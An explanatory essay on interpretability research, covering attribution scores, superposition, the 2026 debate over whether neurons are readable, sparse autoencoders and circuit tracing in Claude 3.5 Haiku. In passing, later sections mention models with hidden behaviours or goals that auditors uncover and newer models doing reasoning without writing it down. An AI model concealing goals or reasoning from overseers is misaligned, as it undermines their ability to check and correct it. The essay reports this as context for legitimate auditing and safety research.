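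Patching, as in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment on Pythia, gives much stronger evidence that an attention pattern matters than the size of its weights does.

### Where the scores help

The theorem doesn't cover every use of these methods. They recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that gradients reliably show whether an output responds to a sufficiently small change in the input. They suspect that gradients did well on some tables of data because the networks trained on them were fairly simple.

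Scores can also reveal mistakes that a classifier's accuracy doesn't. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about atheism from those about Christianity, and it got 94% of unseen messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheism group. Anyone who knows the subject can see that relying on such words won't work elsewhere. A list of words that included the suspicious ones was enough to find the fault, without exact scores.

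A harder test is whether people can predict a model's behaviour from a heatmap. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people curves that each had a peak or a valley hidden among random bumps. A simulated classifier put peaks in one class and valleys in the other. The heatmap showed where to look, but not whether the shape there was a peak or a valley. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the classifier's decision on 20 more.

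| Overlap between heatmap and true location | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so accurate heatmaps helped. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance, but the benefit had almost vanished at 70%. Even with perfectly placed heatmaps, many participants stayed near 50%, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern. The researchers drew the heatmaps themselves, so the experiment measures how much a correct heatmap helps a user, not how often SHAP or LIME would produce one.

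Some explanations identify sets of inputs instead of scoring each input. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies two types. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other inputs are, and a contrastive reason is a set whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. The paper cites experiments in which people predicted models' behaviour better with explanations of this kind than with additive scores. For the AND lamp with both switches on, the only sufficient reason is both switches together, and either switch alone is a contrastive reason. For the OR lamp, either switch alone is a sufficient reason, and the only contrastive reason is both together. These explanations therefore distinguish the two lamps, which the Shapley values did not. Shapley values also have another fault. *A Refutation of Shapley Values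 for Explainability* (2023) proves that an input that appears in no minimal sufficient reason can still get a higher Shapley value than one that does.

Sufficient reasons and Shapley values both depend only on the model's outputs. On the four training cases, the six types of exclusive-or network therefore have the same sufficient reasons and, with both inputs off as the baseline, the same Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues require that networks computing the same function get the same scores, however they compute it. This requirement is reasonable for an applicant who wants to know what to change on a form, but scores that meet it cannot show which procedure a network uses.

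## Why do single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things?

To find out which procedure a network uses, researchers have to look inside it, and a single neuron is the obvious place to start. They can run many photographs through an image classifier and look for what the ones that activate the neuron most strongly have in common. For some neurons the answer is clear, such as curves at one angle or dogs' heads. But in 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, that responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

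Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret. If each of ten neurons in a circuit could represent either of two things, the circuit has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible interpretations. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* described uninterpretable neurons as "a serious roadblock" to understanding how language models work.

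### Five features in two dimensions

For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share directions. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built a toy model in which they could watch this happen. The model receives a list x of feature values, squeezes it into a shorter list h, and then tries to rebuild the original:

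h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the table W is the direction in which the model stores one feature. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, and multiplying by it measures how far h points in each feature's direction. Training adjusts W and the biases b to minimise

loss = average of Σ Iᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Suppose there are five features and h has only two numbers, so that every direction lies in a plane. The model can give two features perpendicular directions and ignore the other three. It can also spread all five around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions 144 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1, the model computes the following:

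| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with h | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After a bias of −0.31 and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With directions 1.2 times as long and a bias of −0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU removes the negative overlaps by itself. The bias acts as a threshold that also removes the 0.31, but it lowers the correct value to 0.69. Longer directions and a slightly larger bias restore that value to 1.

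This works only while one feature is on at a time. If features 1 and 3 are both on, their directions partly cancel. With the settings in the last row, both come out as 0, and feature 2, which lies between them and is off, comes out as 0.45. In a similar example from the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a network that represents "dog" and "heart" at once might read the result as "apple".

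Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning each is usually off. The table below compares the two arrangements for five equally important features, each either 0 or 1. In the first arrangement, the model always outputs the average value for the three features it ignores.

| Chance that each feature is on | Average error, two features stored | Average error, five features sharing |
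|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.0013 |

Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off in models trained on five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the model stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Another model in their blog post had to store 400 features with 30 neurons.

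Larger networks have much more room for this. In 512 dimensions, the size of the original transformer's residual stream, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.04. About 50 other features would have to be active at once to cause as much interference as one neighbour does in the pentagon. Most of what a language model represents is also sparse, since few passages mention any particular ship or programming error.

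Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. If the first number in h were a neuron, the five features would change it by 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it would respond to all of them. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A network could use two neurons to store two features along the diagonals, at right angles to each other. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

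### Early evidence from language models

In 2023, two projects found that people could make sense of very few neurons in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer. Its median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. The other project, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, used a language model to write and test descriptions of neurons. It found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata recounts both projects in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026).

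These results encouraged researchers to stop interpreting neurons individually, and many turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues used this method to extract many interpretable features from their one-layer model.

However, a score may be low because the neuron has no describable role or because the tool uses the wrong evidence. For example, a tool that examines only the text before a token will miss a neuron that predicts the token that comes next. The low score may also be peculiar to one small or old model.

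### The challenge of October 2026

Cammarata now argues in an essay that he and others misread the evidence for superposition, including evidence from his own work. He blames weak tools and older designs, and he thinks researchers can study most neurons directly. The essay spread widely. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year.

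Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the view that people can understand networks. The essay also contradicts part of the company's earlier case for its work. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, describes the use of sparse autoencoders to resolve superposition as a breakthrough.

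Three claims are easy to confuse in this dispute: that a short description can capture what a neuron does, that superposition is false, and that researchers understand the network. Each needs different evidence, because most neurons could have short descriptions even if superposition is real and nobody can say how the network as a whole produces its answers.

### Can a short description capture a neuron?

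Neurons in most current language models differ from the ReLU units described earlier. Each one computes two weighted sums of the residual stream and multiplies them, after passing one of them through a smooth version of ReLU called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(gate sum) × other sum

If the gate sum is 3 and the other sum is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If the gate sum is −3 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only 0.28. Such a neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata calls these its two poles.

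In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of weights.

Comparing 90% with the 1.7% from 2023 exaggerates the change, because the models, tools and criteria all differ. Counting poles instead of whole neurons also raises the score, because a neuron whose positive activations represent one thing and whose negative activations represent something unrelated counts as two poles with one meaning each.

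The result also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether each neuron responds to one thing or several is a matter of judgement, and Cammarata warns against relying on a single score. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on the modular addition network, thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

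Nanda's objection matters because people can find a link between almost any two things once they look for one. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share. But that explanation might fit any two objects with slanting edges. A good description should also work on inputs that weren't used to write it. If Cammarata is right, the neuron should respond to V shapes on things that are neither cats nor cars.

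Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, applied tests of this kind to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a short description, and the researchers then checked what the description was good for:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
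| Replace the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from the description | Recovers 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The 95% is not very impressive because random text is an easy comparison. A judge who knows only that a neuron is "about Colorado" can pick out a passage about Denver from random passages, but might not know whether the neuron also responds to Utah. Errors also matter more when a neuron is rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron is active and when it isn't, fewer than 2% of the passages the judge selects will activate the neuron.

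The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description. In the replacement test, researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted values that a judge had inferred for each token from the description. This undid 73% of the damage, so the description captures most, but not all, of what the neuron's strong activations do for the model. Writing text that activates a neuron more strongly than any natural text shows that the description can apply beyond the examples it was based on.

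Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations by what caused them and how later components used them. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare group of activations for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds

Earlier researchers mostly studied what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes to the output, which is always a multiple of its fixed list of outgoing weights. They translated these lists into words with the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading a model's internal vectors. Shone did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Dunlap is also at Anthropic.

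One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for two kinds of question: those about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and those about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron looks polysemantic if we consider only its inputs, and an automated description of what activates it did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. These results, from researchers outside Goodfire, are good evidence that describing neurons by their effects removes much of the apparent confusion. A description of the inputs is still needed to predict when a neuron that adds "John" will do so.

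In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons were as sparse as the features from sparse autoencoders, and they used neurons directly to trace circuits. This weakened the case against neurons, because researchers had adopted autoencoders partly on the expectation that neurons would do worse.

### Is superposition false?

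The superposition hypothesis predicts that a network short of neurons will store unrelated features in the same neurons, because features that rarely occur together seldom interfere. The older alternative is that a small network draws coarser distinctions, so one neuron responds to many kinds of car where a larger network has a neuron for each.

Cammarata tested this by retraining InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret after retraining. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, but he did not see them mixing unrelated things.

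If this holds up, it is strong evidence that the original network's last layer was confusing because of the network's design, not because it had too few neurons. But Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and people judged which neurons were "easily interpretable". The retrained network also had a different architecture, so its interpretable neurons do not directly show what the original ones were doing. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original architecture and followed its least interpretable neurons during training. They seemed to spread into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

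He calls this spread recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history shows a connection between responses that might seem unrelated to anyone who saw only the finished neuron. Superposition would give no reason to expect such a connection, because it combines features whenever they don't interfere.

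The essay also reconsiders the circuit that first led Olah and Cammarata to propose superposition. In InceptionV1, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog detectors in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata assumed the network was storing the car signal there so that later neurons could recover it, much as the toy model recovers feature 1 from a pentagon. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. Storage that nothing uses would be useless to the network, so this removes the best-known example but does not rule out others.

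Evidence from the early layers of the same network fits his view less well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to these layers and found curve detectors that nobody had found among the individual neurons, filling gaps in the known range. The autoencoders also separated some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. Cammarata's explanation, that deep layers are overloaded, does not obviously account for these results. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, gave more complete and understandable explanations than the most important neurons did. This suggests that neurons were poor units for explaining AlexNet. It does not suggest that AlexNet had more features than neurons, because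 a layer can't have more principal components than neurons.

Language models pose a different problem, since concepts can overlap in the residual stream even if each neuron responds to only one. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in total, and they all write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be perpendicular to one another, so if the neurons represent more than 4,096 separate concepts, some of those concepts must overlap. The toy model is quite similar, since it also squeezes many features into a shorter list of numbers before reading them out again.

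Clean neurons and superposition are therefore compatible. Cammarata's evidence counts against the idea that individual neurons represent arbitrary mixtures of features, particularly in InceptionV1's last layer. Shone and Dunlap's results also count against it for neurons in Llama. Neither result shows that features have separate directions in the residual stream.

### Does anyone understand the network?

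Researchers can describe every neuron in a network and still not know how the network works. In the network that learned modular addition, formulas in sines and cosines described most neurons well, but a list of those waves would not explain how the network adds. Nanda and colleagues also had to work out how the waves combine into a rotation.

This is harder in a large model because many neurons matter at once. Tigges and colleagues tried to reduce the number that matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts for every token, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

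Whether a 2.9% increase in loss is small depends on the comparison. If the loss were 2.0, it would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6% less probability, which is hard to notice in one sentence. But loss falls slowly as models grow. A 2.9% higher loss would correspond to a model with nearly 30% fewer weights, according to the scaling exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia models. This is only a rough conversion between different model families, but it suggests that the weak activations help the model predict tokens.

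inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply, repeated this kind of measurement on 23 open models. It held the rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model needed per token.

| Family | Sizes in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
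| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A larger model can be sparser in percentage terms and still leave people with more to read. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed for one token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold, to 286,000. Reading their descriptions at one per second would take more than three days without a break.

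The reply also found that the figure for Goodfire's model depends on which neurons researchers count. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched the expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, compared with 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

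In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons in the experts looked unusually selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the token itself. It also plans to study the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which its sparsity measurements do not test.

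Facts are spread over many neurons too. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. The neurons involved generally represented related concepts, so Shone and Dunlap call facts distributed but still readable. This helps, but researchers still have to work out how the neurons work together. If a computation passed through ten neurons in a row, and descriptions preserved 73% of the effect at each one, only about 4% would remain. Real networks have parallel paths that may compensate for such losses, but the example shows why good descriptions of single neurons can combine into a poor account of a long computation.

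Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. *Media Monitor* reports that he thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure does not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because Hilton was describing how much of a model's computation people can explain, while Cammarata was describing how many neuron poles have one main job. Hilton's figure is better read as an expert's judgement than as a measurement, since researchers have no agreed unit for a model's inner workings. The number of neurons in the table above still helps explain why he considers the gap so large.

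Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on language models, considers the essay little more than a hunch and does not think it makes the underlying problems any easier. "Hunch" fairly described much of the evidence in October, when the language-model results were still preliminary, but it is less fair after the November experiments, which tested descriptions by prediction and intervention. His other objection has held up better, because none of those experiments shows how large numbers of neurons work together. Nanda finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the outlook for interpretability. Cammarata himself says that some people have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

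A description of a neuron can also fail when the text changes. Shone and Dunlap cite 2021 work that found that explanations of neurons differed between datasets. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers originally wanted to anticipate harmful behaviour, including in situations nobody had tested. A neuron that looks simple in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text might have another role in kinds of text missing from that sample. testingthewaters also notes that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's methods work on leading companies' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the methods to transfer.

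Neurons can be useful before anyone understands the whole network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

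Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved from aiming mainly at a full understanding of models' mechanisms towards more practical work. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has focused more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change partly to the need to investigate misbehaviour that has already occurred and partly to concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

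## How far can a computation be traced from input to output?

GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out which heads produce this answer and what information they pass to one another.

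The measure of the behaviour was the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. This averaged 3.56 over many sentences of this form, so the model typically gave the right name about 35 times (e^3.56) as much probability as the wrong one.

### Switching heads off and swapping their outputs

Ablation replaces a head's output with a neutral value. Using zero can make the model fail for reasons unrelated to the names, because later components may never have received a zero from that head. Wang and colleagues instead used the head's average output on similar sentences with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The average keeps the general form of the sentence but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

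Patching uses the head's output from another particular run. Suppose the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" is 3.5 for the original sentence and −3.5 when Mary gives the drink. A researcher runs the second sentence but inserts one head's output from the first, and the difference rises to −0.7. The head has restored

(−0.7 − (−3.5)) / (3.5 − (−3.5)) = 2.8 / 7 = 40%

of the original behaviour. Wang and colleagues also used path patching, which changes only what one head sends to one later component, so that they could test connections as well as heads.

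They found 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record which token came just before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that record to detect that "John" is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect the repeat by attending directly to the first "John" |
| Subject-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the last word and turn later heads away from "John" |
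| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are off |

The procedure is to find the repeated name, exclude it and copy the other one. When the researchers ablated all the other heads, the score difference between the right and wrong names was 3.10, or 87% of the original, so the right name was still about 22 times as probable as the wrong one.

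A single ablation can understate how much a component matters. Switching off all three name movers reduced the score difference by only 5%, because backup heads replaced them.

This is a good but incomplete account of how the model processes one kind of sentence. The researchers left every MLP running, so the 87% includes the MLPs' contribution. Describing what the MLPs do and what information the heads carry requires units smaller than whole components.

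### A dictionary for activations

Neurons are one possible unit, and sparse autoencoders provide another. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x from one place in a model, converts it into a much longer list f that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, meaning a direction that the autoencoder can add to its reconstruction. The matching row of W_enc determines when that entry is active and how strongly. Training minimises

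loss = |x − x′|² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises every active entry, with weight λ. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the second penalty with tiny values of f and very long directions.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows why the second term is necessary. Suppose x points along the first direction and has length 1. The autoencoder can rebuild x perfectly using either the first entry alone, at a value of 1, or the two neighbouring entries, each at a value of 1.62. The penalty is lower for the single entry because its value is 1, while the two neighbours' values add up to 3.24.

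The penalty also makes the autoencoder reconstruct the activation too weakly. With one active entry f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the autoencoder uses 0.9 instead of 1. Later designs reduce this error.

Researchers label an entry by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Sparse autoencoders soon worked on models much larger than the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues. In May 2024, Anthropic reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers held that entry's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

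### Entries that split, vanish or change

A dictionary can have many readable entries and still not match the set of features the model uses. Barez and colleagues list several ways dictionaries go wrong.

Some entries are dead, meaning they are never active. In the 34-million-entry dictionary, about 65% of entries were not active on any of ten million tokens.

Other entries split when the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found that an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, became three narrower entries in a larger dictionary. Neither dictionary is clearly wrong, so the number of features depends partly on how many entries the researchers allow.

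An entry can also be inactive on inputs that its label seems to cover. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described an entry for words that begin with S that was not active on the word "short". The penalty can cause this. If "begins with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, using both entries adds 2 to the penalty. A single entry that points halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with a value of 1.41. The autoencoder therefore reduces the penalty by folding the first letter into the entry for "short" and leaving the entry for S inactive.

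Finally, the result depends on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 entries on the same part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different seeds. They reported in 2025 that the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their entries.

Reconstruction errors may be an even bigger problem. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations at one layer with a reconstruction typically makes a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq pointed out that small changes in loss can hide this, because reducing loss from 2.0 to 1.5 is much harder than reducing it from 5.0 to 4.5. Neel Nanda replied that it is difficult to find the right scaling curve for converting loss into computing power, so the estimate is rough.

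### Losing to a simple probe

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published results on whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, recognising harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared a classifier built from a few readable dictionary entries with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They had expected the first classifier to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of request, but the probe did better.

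The probe has an advantage over a classifier that reads only a few dictionary entries, because it can use any direction in the activations and therefore information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes similarly poor results from trying to make models forget particular knowledge. The researchers still consider autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal. When the target is already known, they recommend collecting labelled examples instead. Autoencoders remain in use, and the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool".

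### Replacing the MLPs

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computes the next ones. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, again using only a few active features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, the features there and the predicted MLP output are

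a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) · x(l))

y′(l) = sum of W_dec(k→l) · a(k) over all layers k up to l

JumpReLU turns values below a threshold into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. As before, the loss has one term for errors and one for active features:

loss = Σ |y′(l) − y(l)|² + λ · Σ tanh(c · |dᵢ| · aᵢ)

Here dᵢ combines all the output directions of feature i, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty for a strongly active feature is only a little larger than for a moderately active one. This reduces the pressure to make every value too small.

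A replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of all its MLPs. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement had 10 million features, and its most probable next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement often fails to match the original, partly because errors at one layer change the input to the next.

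To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make two repairs. They record the difference between each MLP's real output and the predicted one, and add it back as an error term. They also hold the attention patterns and the rescaling before each component at their values in the original model. On that prompt, the repaired model gives exactly the same output as the original, although it may compute that output differently.

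### Drawing the graph

The repairs make it possible to divide up the causes of each feature's activation. With attention and rescaling fixed, the input to a feature, before its threshold, is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error terms. Each contribution is

activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

An attribution graph shows features as nodes and these contributions as arrows. Suppose the total input to a "Texas" feature is 5, of which 3.5 comes from "Dallas" features, 0.5 from "state" features and 1 from an error term. The graph then accounts for 80% of the input. The error term represents what the transcoder missed in the original model's computation. It has no incoming arrows and nobody can interpret it, so the other 20% cannot be traced further.

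Only about a hundred features are active at each token, but a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the parts of the graph that have little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the nodes to a tenth and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand to make a diagram that people can read.

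A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress or add groups of features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could get there through a stored association between Dallas and Austin, or by first working out that the state is Texas.

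In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together promote "Austin". A shortcut also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

The researchers suppressed each group in turn. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that were not capitals.

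They then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and collected the features for California. When they went back to the original prompt, suppressed the Texas features and added the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real, because a stored association between Dallas and Austin could not produce the capital of California. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, so the second step may be partly specialised for states.

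### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once.

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92".
2. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

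The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Neither path would be enough alone. The pair feature works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums, but the method taught at school has no step like the rough estimate.

The same pair feature is active in texts that do not look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

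The model can also use a result as an intermediate step. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as an answer, but they also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features detect that the expression isn't finished and help the model reach 27.

Tracing can reveal steps that are hard to guess from the output. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet that ended in "rabbit", features for that word were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing these features affected the final word only when the change was made at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

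### Where the trace breaks off

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes and say that even those show only a small part of what the model does. A new prompt may therefore not give a diagram as clear as the one for Dallas.

The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows which information a head moved but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly directed attention, which the method could not show. The *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a July 2025 extension that explains attention patterns through interactions between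 features.

The labels given to features can also be misleading. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to the word "green" and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature concerned the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. When the question asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

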